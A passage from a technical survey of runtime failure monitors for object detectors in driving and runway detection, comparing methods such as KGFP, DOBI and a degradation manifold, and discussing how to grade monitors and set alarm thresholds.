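Zimmermann and colleagues restrict the label to people. An image is unsafe if the detector, YOLOv8, misses at least one person in it, and safe if every person has a matching box. Their method, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), compares the detector's features with those of DINO, the general-purpose vision network that describes an image with 768 numbers. Both networks stay frozen. The monitor works as follows:

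1. It brings the detector's three feature maps to the same size, lets them exchange information through attention, and adds them together.
2. It cuts the result into patches of 4 by 4 cells and processes these with attention layers, two of which also read the DINO vector.
3. It pools the patches and projects them to a vector *a* of 64 numbers.
4. A separate five-layer network turns the DINO vector into another vector *b* of 64 numbers.

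The score *s* is the cosine of the angle between *a* and *b*, and training treats (1 − *s*)/2 as the probability that the image is unsafe. If *s* is 0.9, this probability is 0.05. If the detector missed someone in that image, the loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.0, and training pushes the two vectors apart. In operation, the monitor accepts an image if *s* exceeds 0.843.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose the angle so that meaningless input would trigger an alarm by default. The cosine between two random vectors in 64 dimensions is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125, so 0.843 is almost seven standard deviations away. But a trained network does not produce random vectors when given unfamiliar images, so the argument should be tested on such images.

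The evaluation uses COCO-O, which has six kinds of images: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 detects in the images each monitor accepts. The threshold is set on COCO to reject 5% of safe images.

| Monitor | COCO | COCO-O, weather | COCO-O, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept everything) | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
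| Gram matrices | 65.4 | 67.8 | 29.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 67.3 | 32.4 |
| Classifier on DINO features | 69.1 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

On COCO, the share of missed people in accepted images falls from 35.7% to 15.5%. The monitor only removes images, so the detector does not find anyone new. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images the monitor rejects, but the recall figures imply that at least 24% of the people are in rejected images. If a share *q* of all people appear in accepted images, the detector finds 0.845*q* of all people there. This cannot exceed the 0.643 it finds in total, so *q* is at most 76%. A vehicle would need another way to handle the rejected images.

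The label also depends heavily on how many people an image shows. If the detector found each person independently with a probability of 64.3%, an image with one person would be labelled safe 64% of the time and an image with ten people about 1% of the time. Real detections are not independent, but a monitor could still do well largely by recognising crowds. The paper does not include a comparison with a simple count of detected people, which would show how much of the gain comes from recognising crowds.

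Zimmermann and colleagues write in their abstract that KGFP performs strongly across the COCO-O sets and outperforms the baselines "by large margins". The margins are large on COCO, but on COCO-O the average lead over nearest neighbours is 1.4 points. Nearest neighbours beats KGFP on handmade objects (38.5% to 37.0%), and ViM beats it on sketches (34.1% to 29.5%). They also write in their conclusion that KGFP achieves 85% recall on new domains, which their results contradict.

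KGFP's ranking of images is more reliable than its fixed threshold. Its average AUROC on COCO-O, which measures how well it separates safe images from unsafe ones, is 80.3%, compared with 68.9% for nearest neighbours. The main weakness seems to be that a threshold set on COCO accepts too many unfamiliar images. In the cartoons that KGFP accepts, the detector finds only 19.3% of the people, so unfamiliar input does not reliably produce a wide angle.

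Zimmermann and colleagues fitted the generic distances to safe images only, so these monitors had no failures to learn from and are weak baselines on COCO. A fairer comparison replaces the angle with an ordinary classifier and keeps the same features and labels. This classifier reaches 83.7% on COCO and 34.2% on COCO-O, so the angle adds 0.8 points on COCO and nothing on COCO-O. Most of the improvement must come from the labels and from combining the two sets of features. DINO's contribution is less clear because the paper's comparisons do not include a version trained on the detector's features alone.

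One practical problem is that the failure labels come from COCO's training photographs, which YOLOv8 was also trained on. Another is that DINO has to process every image, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay this adds. They suggest running the check on only some frames of a video.

### Inferring the detector's operating curves

Detector Operating Behavior Inference (DOBI), from Becker and colleagues, estimates the recall, precision and number of false boxes the detector would have at each confidence threshold under current conditions. The system can then choose a better threshold, whereas an alarm that the detector has probably missed someone leaves it with few options.

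Becker and colleagues start with 8,706 COCO photographs of people and apply 17 degradations at each severity from 3 to 5, which gives 52 versions of each photograph, including the original. They run YOLOv10-Nano, a small detector, on all of them. For each of 18 conditions (clean, plus one for each degradation), they pool the detections and measure recall, precision and false boxes per image at every threshold. The resulting curves are the label for every image in that condition.

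From pooled features at three levels of the detector, a small network predicts the curves at 16 thresholds, and smooth interpolation fills the gaps. The network does not learn the names of the conditions. When an image could come from several conditions, the best prediction is the average

*B̂*(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *p*(*w*|*z*) *B*<sub>*w*</sub>(*τ*),

where *B*<sub>*w*</sub>(*τ*) is the measured curve for condition *w* at threshold *τ*, and *p*(*w*|*z*) the probability of that condition given the features *z*. For example, suppose an image is noisy with a probability of 0.7 and blurred with a probability of 0.3, and recall at some threshold is 0.40 under noise and 0.60 under blur. The best prediction for recall is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.46. If the features reveal nothing, the prediction is simply the average over all conditions.

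One use of the curves is to choose the threshold with the highest *F*<sub>1</sub>, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best threshold varies widely because degradation lowers the scores of correct boxes. The table compares DOBI with fixed thresholds of 0.26, the best for clean images, and 0.175, the best for the average of all conditions. The last column uses the true best threshold for each condition, which is unavailable at run time.

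| Condition | Best threshold | *F*<sub>1</sub> at 0.26 | *F*<sub>1</sub> at 0.175 | *F*<sub>1</sub> with DOBI | Best possible *F*<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.272 | 0.862 | 0.847 | 0.859 | 0.863 |
| Fog | 0.277 | 0.810 | 0.802 | 0.806 | 0.811 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.113 | 0.441 | 0.476 | 0.484 | 0.486 |
| Glass blur | 0.079 | 0.518 | 0.556 | 0.585 | 0.586 |
| Pixelation | 0.048 | 0.354 | 0.378 | 0.410 | 0.410 |
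| Average of all 18 | – | 0.6407 | 0.6536 | 0.6604 | 0.6620 |

DOBI recovers 93% of the difference between the clean threshold's result and the best possible result. Lowering the threshold to 0.175 for every image, which requires no monitor, achieves about two-thirds of DOBI's gain. But this fixed threshold loses 1.5 points on clean images, compared with 0.3 for DOBI. The average counts clean images as only one of eighteen conditions, so it understates DOBI's advantage for a camera whose images are usually clean.

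The improvement comes entirely from extra recall. Over all images, recall rises from 51.2% to 56.6%, while precision falls from 88.8% to 79.9% and false boxes per image rise from 0.15 to 0.33. A system that must limit false boxes can instead use the same curves to maximize recall within a set limit. With a limit of 0.1 per image, using the raw predictions led to violations in about 10 of the 18 conditions. A correction based on labelled validation images eliminated the violations and gave a recall of 46.2%, compared with 43.8% for a cautious fixed threshold.

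DOBI describes conditions and cannot identify which image contains a miss. When Becker and colleagues replaced its per-image thresholds with one average threshold per condition, the average *F*<sub>1</sub> rose slightly to 0.6607.

The improvement in the curves also appeared with two larger detectors, but these tests exposed a failure on pixelated images. The best threshold for YOLO11-m on these images is about 0.004, while DOBI's two lowest thresholds are 0 and 0.067. The monitor selected 0 for more than 99% of these images, which led to about 1.8 false boxes per image.

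### Where a simple lookup does as well

Because there are only 18 conditions, a simpler method is to train a classifier to identify the condition and then look up that condition's stored curves. A hard lookup uses the curves of the most probable condition, and a soft lookup averages the stored curves, weighted by the probability of each condition. The table shows the average error of the predicted curves. The version of DOBI with 32 thresholds removes part of the interpolation error.

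| Method | Known conditions | Unseen severities 2 and 4 | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all conditions | 0.121 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| DOBI, 16 thresholds | 0.044 | 0.060 | 0.089 |
| DOBI, 32 thresholds | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| Hard lookup | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.094 |
| Soft lookup | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.084 |

On the known conditions, both lookups reconstruct the curves better than DOBI, even though the classifier identifies the right condition for only 76% of images. Its mistakes often have little effect because different degradations can have similar curves. The soft lookup's *F*<sub>1</sub> of 0.6608 is practically the same as DOBI's.

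Becker and colleagues wrote down a prediction before testing that DOBI would do better on severities between those in training. They trained it on severities 1, 3 and 5 and tested it on 2 and 4. The result refuted the prediction by a small margin.

On 650 new combinations of two degradations, DOBI had a lower mean error than the soft lookup, mostly because it made fewer large errors. The lookup was slightly better on a typical combination, and DOBI had the lower error in only 46% of the comparisons. The difference in *F*<sub>1</sub> was about 0.001, so an engineer with a known list of conditions could start with the lookup and lose little.

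### Day, night and weather

Tests on synthetic degradations don't show whether the method works on real roads. Becker and colleagues compared the detector's curves for vehicles across conditions in BDD100K. Daytime rain and snow changed the curves about as little as drawing a new sample from the same weather. Night changed them at least three times as much. There were too few foggy images to draw a conclusion about fog.

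They therefore trained a monitor on six combinations of scene (city, motorway or residential street) and time (day or night). Its curve error for vehicles was 0.031, compared with 0.068 for the average curve and 0.037 for a baseline that used only image brightness. The soft lookup again had a lower error, 0.024. The new thresholds raised *F*<sub>1</sub> by only 0.005 for vehicles and 0.006 for people. For people in the city at night, the average curve was more accurate than the monitor's prediction.

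Part of the signal came from the scenes. Vehicles usually appear smaller in motorway images than in city images, which changes the detector's curves even if the camera works perfectly. This helps a monitor that predicts errors, but the results on BDD100K therefore do not measure sensitivity to image quality alone.

### Estimating accuracy over a set of images

An operator who sends vehicles to a new city may want to know how accurate the detector is there before anyone has labelled the images. Several methods estimate that accuracy from the stability of the detector's boxes.

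In *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) run the detector twice on each image, the second time with part of its feature maps switched off. They pair the boxes from the two runs and score the detector by the average IoU of the pairs over the whole test set. If three pairs have IoUs of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the score is 0.75. They found a strong positive correlation between this score and mAP across test environments.

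If the detector misses a pedestrian in both runs, there is no pair of boxes to compare, so the miss does not lower the stability score. The method therefore works to the extent that misses become more common when unstable boxes do.

*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a detector's accuracy from its candidate boxes before duplicate removal. It measures how closely the candidates agree in position with the boxes that remain, and how confident the overlapping candidates are. If ten candidates cover a car almost identically, the final box is more credible than if they are scattered around it. To relate these measures to accuracy, the paper builds a collection of image sets with corruptions of varying severity, and it reports better estimates than earlier methods. Candidate and final boxes can't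 be compared this way in detectors that skip duplicate removal, such as YOLOv10.

These methods suit periodic checks better than alarms, because an average over a test set does not show which frame is dangerous. Estimates from small test sets are also unreliable. When Becker and colleagues measured the detector's curves with true labels, the typical sampling error was 0.024 with 200 images and 0.009 with 1,200. Estimating without labels adds its own error to this sampling error.

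### Failures that were absent from training

A common objection to all these monitors is that they learn only the failures in their training data. Becker and colleagues tested this by training DOBI without one degradation and then evaluating it on that degradation. The table shows the error of the predicted precision-recall curve for the omitted degradation.

| Degradation left out | DOBI without it | Average of the other conditions | DOBI trained on it |
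|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.085 | 0.229 | 0.062 |
| Fog | 0.098 | 0.181 | 0.054 |
| Glass blur | 0.161 | 0.099 | 0.051 |

The monitor handled Gaussian noise well, probably because three other kinds of noise remained in its training data. For glass blur, it did worse than a prediction that ignores the image. The chosen threshold missed the best value, 0.079, by 0.11 on average. An upward error of that size would put the threshold at about 0.19, close to the best thresholds for the other types of blur (0.17 to 0.19). This suggests that the monitor treated glass blur as ordinary blur, although glass blur harms the detector more.

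The same can happen with a familiar degradation at a new strength. In the test on severities 2 and 4, each trained method did worse than the average curve in 9 to 12 of the 34 conditions. The gap was widest for reduced contrast at severity 4, where the average curve had an error of 0.026 and DOBI with 32 thresholds had 0.129.

Other results are more encouraging. Rahman and colleagues' window monitor worked on video from a third dataset, and their single-frame monitor lost only a few points when moved from KITTI to BDD100K, though it lost 12 to 21 points when moved from BDD100K to KITTI. The objection therefore describes a real risk, but the size of the loss depends on whether the new failures resemble those in training in both appearance and effect.

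Monitors trained only on images without failures do not avoid the problem. On ordinary COCO images, the Gram, nearest-neighbour and ViM scores separated safe images from unsafe ones with an AUROC of 52.5% to 54.3%, barely above chance, because most of the missed people were in images that did not look unusual. Predicting such misses seems to require examples of them. Engineers can add examples with combined degradations and local road data, and run a separate image-quality check for conditions the examples do not cover. Each new version of the detector makes different errors, so engineers have to update the labels and retrain the monitor for each version.

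## What the test results show and what they leave out

On the mixed COCO test, the degradation manifold scores the degraded image higher than the clean one in 89% of pairs at severity 1 and 97% at severity 5. The calculation doesn't use the detector's boxes, so the result doesn't show whether the detector fails on the flagged images. It also doesn't show whether the monitor works as well in real weather, because software produced the degradations.

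### Separation is not harm

The manifold separates images with Gaussian noise from clean images with an AUROC of 99.9% at every severity, but the harm to a detector varies far more. When Dario and colleagues added Gaussian noise at three strengths to their runway images, the share of images with a detection error was 31.9% at the first strength, 60.0% at the second and 81.6% at the third. A monitor that perfectly separated the noisy images from the clean ones would have an AUROC of 100% at all three strengths. AUROC therefore doesn't measure how much the noise harms the detector.

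The manifold's AUROC is close to this ceiling on much of the standard corruption suite. At severity 1, it is above 98% for 13 of the 19 corruption types. For JPEG compression, it falls slightly from 99.99% at severity 1 to 99.95% at severity 5, although the compression removes more detail.

Becker and colleagues tested whether AUROC is related to harm at all. They took the 24 image-quality distortions at five severities, which gives 120 conditions. For each condition they measured the manifold's AUROC and the relative accuracy loss of YOLOv10,

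ΔmAP = 100 × (mAP<sub>clean</sub> − mAP<sub>degraded</sub>) / mAP<sub>clean</sub>.

If mAP falls from 50 to 40, for example, the loss is 20%.

The Pearson correlation between AUROC and mAP loss was 0.41. It measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and its square gives the share of the variation in mAP loss that a line accounts for, about 16%. The Spearman correlation, which applies the same formula to ranks, was 0.85. Kendall's correlation, which compares the conditions two at a time, was 0.65. Ignoring ties, the condition with the higher AUROC also had the larger loss in about 83% of pairs.

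Five invented conditions show how the first two figures can differ so much.

| Condition | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (%) | 50 | 98 | 99 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Relative mAP loss (%) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 80 |

Both rows rise at every step, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only 0.44, because AUROC barely changes from B to E while the loss grows sixteenfold. Becker and colleagues explain their own result the same way.

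The rank correlation is good evidence that conditions the manifold detects easily tend to be harmful, but it probably overstates how well the monitor compares different kinds of damage. A more severe distortion is usually both easier to detect and more harmful, so severity alone produces part of the correlation. The five severities of a distortion are not independent observations, which makes the published p-value of 5 × 10<sup>−34</sup> far too small. The manifold also trained on this family of distortions. In the standard suite, so many AUROCs lie between 99% and 100% that their order would mean little.

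### From a condition to a single image

A correlation across conditions doesn't show whether the monitor can identify the individual images that the detector will get wrong, because each of the 120 points summarises thousands of images. Suppose a detector fails on 10% of lightly blurred images and 50% of heavily blurred ones. If the monitor scores every lightly blurred image 0.2 and every heavily blurred one 0.8, its scores correlate perfectly with the failure rates across the two conditions. But the heavily blurred images all have the same score whether the detector fails on them or not, so within that group the monitor does no better than chance at telling failures from successes. This matters in practice because a camera in a fog bank may supply images from a single condition for an hour.

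The correlation also uses AUROC, which is computed over a whole test set, while a running monitor has only the current image's score. Even if AUROC tracked harm perfectly, the score would not measure harm, because the manifold's mean score falls as Gaussian noise gets stronger.

### Real weather

Becker and colleagues also tested the manifold on three driving datasets with real weather. Seeing Through Fog (Bijelic and colleagues, 2020) includes dense fog and heavy snow. BDD100K has labels for clear and rainy images. DSERT-RoLL (2026) combines several kinds of camera with radar and laser scanners, and grades its weather as light or heavy. In each dataset, the monitor had to separate bad-weather images from clear-weather ones. Becker and colleagues trained one version of the manifold without synthetic weather and another with it. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

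| Dataset | Weather | Without synthetic weather | With synthetic weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | heavy snow | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Seeing Through Fog | dense fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Seeing Through Fog | heavy rain | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| BDD100K | heavy rain | 65.0 | 88.5 |
| DSERT-RoLL | heavy snow | 85.3 | 95.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | heavy rain | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | dense fog | 91.0 | 97.3 |
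| DSERT-RoLL | light snow | 51.3 | 81.0 |
| DSERT-RoLL | light rain | 60.3 | 77.6 |

When trained without synthetic weather, the manifold separates the suite's synthetic fog with an AUROC of about 99%, but real dense fog with only 77.4% and 91.0%. A likely reason is that the suite adds haze to a flat photograph, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones.

Synthetic weather in training helps in every row. The 23.6-point gain on rain is surprising because the suite contains no rain. It does contain spatter on the lens, and Becker and colleagues kept rainy BDD100K images with visible marks on the windscreen, so spatter could explain part of the gain if the training included it. They write that the gain is smaller for light weather than for heavy weather, but in their results light snow has the largest gain, 29.7 points, compared with 10.0 for heavy snow in the same dataset.

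The weather test covers only the manifold, so the manifold's lead over BRISQUE and the feature distances has been shown only on synthetic corruptions. The test also does not measure the detector's accuracy. In tests by Michaelis and colleagues, detector accuracy barely fell on rainy images, many of which showed only a wet road.

### The effect of choosing clear-cut images

Becker and colleagues sorted the rainy images in BDD100K and Seeing Through Fog by hand and kept only those with obvious effects, such as streaks of rain or reduced visibility. From DSERT-RoLL, they used only heavy-weather images in the main test and reported the light-weather results separately.

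This selection of images is reasonable, because a sharp photograph of a wet road is not degraded, and a test that counts it as degraded penalises the monitor for a correct answer. However, it also removes the borderline images on which a monitor is most likely to be wrong, and the people who chose the images had also built the monitor.

The DSERT-RoLL results give a rough idea of the effect of including light snow. If light and heavy snow are compared with the same clear images, the AUROC for an equal mixture is the average of their separate AUROCs. Using the mixture lowers the AUROC for snow from 85.3% to 68.3% without synthetic weather in training, and from 95.3% to 88.2% with it. Cars drive in both kinds of snow, so the mixed figures are closer to what an operator should expect, though the right proportions depend on the climate.

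Unlike the COCO test, the real-weather test compares images of different scenes. Rainy images may contain more headlights, fewer pedestrians or different roads. These differences could help or hinder the monitor, and the published AUROCs do not separate their effect from that of the weather on image quality.

### Should a monitor be graded on unusual inputs or on errors?

Guérin and colleagues argue against using out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as the target. They consider it a poor stand-in for detecting a model's errors, partly because nobody can say where the training distribution ends. Even a dataset's own test images, which researchers usually count as in-distribution, almost always lie outside the region that the training images span, because the space of images has as many dimensions as an image has pixels. People can't settle the boundary by picking out strange images either,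 because images that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for the network.

One way to avoid the ambiguity is to define a set of images as out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This definition could reveal a loss of performance over weeks of operation, but it doesn't apply to individual images.

Even with a clear boundary, the share of errors that a perfect OOD monitor catches depends on how often unusual images occur. Suppose a classifier gets 6.3% of ordinary pictures wrong, as in the group's brightness example. In a test with 10,000 ordinary pictures and 10,000 pictures of unknown classes, it would make 630 errors on the ordinary pictures and 10,000 on the unknown classes. A perfect OOD monitor would catch the latter, which are 94% of all errors. With only 100 pictures of unknown classes, the same monitor would catch 100 of 730 errors, or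 14%.

Which monitor looks best also depends on what it is meant to catch. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 combinations of dataset and network. One of them, Outside-the-Box, records the range of each internal feature over the training images and flags any image with a feature outside its range. It caught the largest share of the classifiers' errors but did not stand out at catching OOD images.

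Becker and colleagues take the opposing view. They argue that nobody can collect and label every failure an unknown shift might cause, so they test whether a monitor separates clean from degraded images and treat its score as a warning. This is a strong argument about training, as DOBI's poor result on unseen glass blur illustrates.

But the argument is not an answer to Guérin and colleagues, whose monitors also train without examples of failure. Their claim is about how monitors are graded. The corrupted COCO images still have their hand-drawn boxes, so Becker and colleagues could have checked how well the manifold's score predicts failure on each image, as well as testing separation. The argument is stronger for real weather, because sorting photographs into clear and foggy takes far less work than drawing a box around every car, and in dense fog a person may not see the cars either.

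Evaluators who grade a detector on its errors must also decide which errors to tolerate and how many, because a rule that counts any missed object as a failure would fail most crowded images.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest a sensible way to use both ideas. They grade a monitor on the errors it catches, but want the tests to include every threat identified in a safety analysis, because a monitor that catches errors in some conditions may miss them in others.

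### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues grade their runway monitors on errors, with three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the runway version, each measure is a share of all test images:

- *Safety gain* is the share on which the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
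- *Residual hazard* is the share on which the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- *Availability cost* is the share on which the detector is right and the monitor rejects the image.

Suppose the detector is wrong on four of ten images, and the monitor rejects three of these and two of the six that the detector gets right. The safety gain is 0.3, the residual hazard 0.1 and the availability cost 0.2. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's error rate without a monitor, here 0.4. The monitor's miss rate is 0.1/0.4 = 25%, and its false alarm rate is 0.2/0.6 = 33%.

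The three measures separate a monitor's benefits from its drawbacks, while the DAQ score mixes these decisions with the quality of the boxes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the three measures for a monitor in self-driving cars.

### Runway detection on ordinary images

The runway detector is a small YOLOv5 network. Dario and colleagues trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They report errors on 20.2% of the test images, but their recall of 78.1% implies errors on at least 21.9%, because each image shows exactly one runway and missing it counts as an error.

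They built one simple monitor for each of their three questions. The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks the flight data, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. Like Outside-the-Box, the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor groups the internal features of correct training detections into boxes and flags a new detection whose features fall outside every box. It leaves out incorrect detections, as recommended by Guérin and colleagues, who found that doing so raised the share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77.

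The last column below is not from the paper. It gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
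| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the three monitors catch almost half of the errors, but they reject 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught nearly as many errors. Among the images the monitors accept, the error rate is 0.105/0.592 = 17.7%, only slightly below the original 20.2%. The OMS monitor alone lowers the error rate to 18.1% while rejecting a quarter as many images.

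Dario and colleagues observe that the combined monitors' gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, and take this as a sign that the monitors complement one another. That is weak evidence. If each monitor had caught the same share of errors but independently of the others, the combined safety gain would have been 0.102, slightly more than the measured 0.097.

The ODD monitor should be judged by a different standard because it enforces the conditions under which the system is allowed to operate. Outside the approach cone, a correct detection may be of no use, so counting the monitor's rejections there as lost availability makes it look worse than it is. This reasoning doesn't apply to the OOD monitor, which rejects images only because the detector might be wrong.

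### Runway detection on corrupted images

The second experiment applies five corruptions at three strengths to every test image and leaves the flight data unchanged, so the ODD monitor has nothing new to detect. The table shows some of the results for the other two monitors.

| Corruption and strength | Detector wrong | OOD safety gain | OOD availability cost | OMS safety gain | OMS availability cost |
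|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise 1 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| Fog 1 | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Fog 3 | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Frosted blur 2 | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |

Under the mildest noise, the OOD monitor catches every error, but only because it rejects 99.8% of the images. The detector was right on 68% of them. In the strongest fog, the monitor rejects 95% of the images, and the error rate among those is 29.7%, almost the same as the 29.3% among all the foggy images. In both cases the monitor correctly flags the images as unusual, so it would score close to full marks on a test of how well it separates unusual images from normal ones, but it is no better at finding the detector's errors than rejecting every image would be.

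Frosted blur at the middle strength almost doubles the detector's error rate, to 38.6%, but the OOD monitor rejects 19.4% of the images, about the same share as without any corruption. The blur evidently leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges within their usual ranges.

Dario and colleagues accept the high availability cost on corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. If 1% of images had mild noise, rejecting nearly all of them would add only about 0.007 to the overall availability cost. The monitor's rejections of ordinary images are a bigger problem, since they already add 0.150. The paper concludes that the system's availability with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical use.

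The OMS monitor does badly on noise. According to the availability figures, at the strongest noise level it rejects 46% of the images that the detector handles correctly (0.085 of 0.184) but only 6% of those on which the detector fails (0.047 of 0.816). This pattern would be expected if most failures are missed runways, because the monitor examines the features of reported detections and has nothing to flag when noise removes the detection. Dario and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that monitors tied to the model suffer from the same disturbances as the model. They recommend running the OOD monitor first and leaving the finer decisions to the OMS monitor.

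### Counting accidents instead of images

Even an error count treats all errors alike, although missing a pedestrian on the pavement is less serious than missing one in front of the car. The general definitions of 2022 therefore use consequences. Let *S* be the total safety reward over the time steps that follow a prediction, and *M* the total reward for progress with the mission. Averaged over situations,

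safety gain = *S*<sub>monitored</sub> − *S*<sub>alone</sub>,

residual hazard = *S*<sub>perfect</sub> − *S*<sub>monitored</sub>,

availability cost = *M*<sub>alone</sub> − *M*<sub>monitored</sub>,

where "alone" means the system without a monitor and "perfect" means a system whose perception makes no mistakes.

Guerin and colleagues applied these definitions in the CARLA driving simulator. In their scene, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency brake relies on a YOLOv5 detector to detect the pedestrian. The monitor stops the car if image contrast falls too low or if boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with different image faults.

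| What the evaluation counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches three-quarters of frame-level errors with few false alarms, but it prevents only half of the accidents and cuts driving time by 80%. Driving time falls this much because one alarm ends the run, so an early false alarm loses the rest of it. If 6.5% of frames raised false alarms independently, the chance of driving for 100 frames without one would be about 0.1%.

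The experiment exaggerates how much false alarms disrupt driving, because a real car could slow down or drive on after one. It is also small, since an accident rate of 15% in 53 runs is about eight accidents, of which the monitor prevented about four. But the comparison shows that even a low false alarm rate per frame can make a vehicle unusable.

A false alarm can also reduce safety. The same paper tests a monitor for drones that must make an emergency landing in a city. Instead of an object detector, the drone uses a network that labels each pixel as road, building, vegetation and so on, and the monitor re-examines the proposed landing zones at higher resolution. The monitor's safety gain is 0.805 when measured by the unsafe zones it rejects, but 0.108 when measured by the safety of the place where the drone finally lands. If the monitor rejects the only safe zone, the drone stops its motors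 and opens a parachute wherever it is.

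## Turning a score into an alarm and a response

The simulated car in the previous section lost most of its driving time because one false alarm ended the run. Raising the threshold or waiting for several suspicious frames reduces false alarms, but both make the system slower to react to real trouble. How many false alarms the system can tolerate depends on how it responds to an alarm.

### Setting the threshold

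An engineer runs the monitor on clean validation images and picks a threshold that only a chosen share of the scores exceeds, which is the target false alarm rate. With 5,000 images and a target rate of 5%, the threshold lies between the 250th and 251st highest scores. Becker and colleagues keep the threshold fixed as long as the monitor stays in the same kind of deployment.

The number of validation images limits how low the target false-alarm rate can be. With 5,000 independent images, the standard error on a 5% rate is about 0.3 percentage points, and with 200 it is about 1.5. For a target of one false alarm in 1,000 frames, only five of the 5,000 images would score above the threshold, and a set of 200 would usually contain none. The images should come from many drives, because video frames are not independent and 5,000 consecutive frames at 30 frames a second cover less than three minutes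 of one drive.

The images also have to be clean. If 2% of them are degraded and receive the highest scores, they account for two of the five percentage points above the threshold. The threshold is then too high, so the actual false alarm rate is about 3% and there are more misses than planned.

A 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all clean images. If night frames make up a tenth of them and cause all the false alarms, the monitor flags half of the clean night frames and none of the clean day ones. Separate thresholds for day and night would correct this.

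A new camera or site can shift the scores of clean images and raise the false alarm rate, because cameras differ in noise, sharpening and compression, and sites differ in their scenes. The engineer may then have to set a new threshold, which requires clean images from the new camera or site but no retraining.

### Error rates at a fixed threshold

The table shows the percentage of degraded COCO images that each monitor misses when its threshold accepts 95% of clean images. The manifold and the histograms use YOLOv10.

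| Monitor | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold | 26.3 | 19.7 | 21.0 | 12.1 | 8.8 |
| ARNIQA distance | 56.0 | 48.2 | 44.2 | 38.9 | 37.3 |
| Activation histograms | 89.0 | 83.3 | 74.7 | 59.7 | 40.2 |
| Class entropy (Faster R-CNN, energy score) | 87.7 | 81.0 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 |
| Confidence (RetinaNet, NLL) | 90.0 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 66.5 | 53.3 |

The manifold's lead over the histograms is larger here than AUROC suggests. At severity 5, its AUROC is 11 points higher, but it misses less than a quarter as many images.

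The threshold can instead be set to catch 95% of degraded images. The manifold then also flags 57.1% of clean images when the degradation is at severity 1 and 8.8% when it is at severity 5, so catching nearly all mild degradation is impractical with single frames.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 of a camera's 10,000 frames (1%) are degraded at severity 1 and the other 9,900 are clean. The manifold flags about 74 of the degraded frames and 495 (5%) of the clean ones, so only about 13% of the 569 alarms are correct.

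Reducing misses would hardly help, because even if a monitor caught all 100 degraded frames at the same false alarm rate, only 17% of its alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the manifold would have to keep catching 74 degraded frames while its false alarm rate fell to about 0.75%. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but also makes the manifold miss more degraded frames.

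At 30 frames a second, a minute of clean video has 1,800 frames. If the system judges each frame separately, a 5% false alarm rate produces 90 false alarms in that minute.

Whether 13% is too low depends on the response. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing such limits based on the consequences of the decisions that follow. In its example, a player can keep $20 or give it up to open a box that holds either $100 or nothing. The paper says opening the box pays if the probability of finding the money is at least 25%, but the correct figure is 20%, because 0.2 × $100 equals the $20 given up.

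The same reasoning applies to an alarm. Let *F* be the cost of responding to a clean image and *M* the cost of ignoring a degraded one. If the response removes the danger, it is worthwhile when the probability *p* that the image is degraded satisfies

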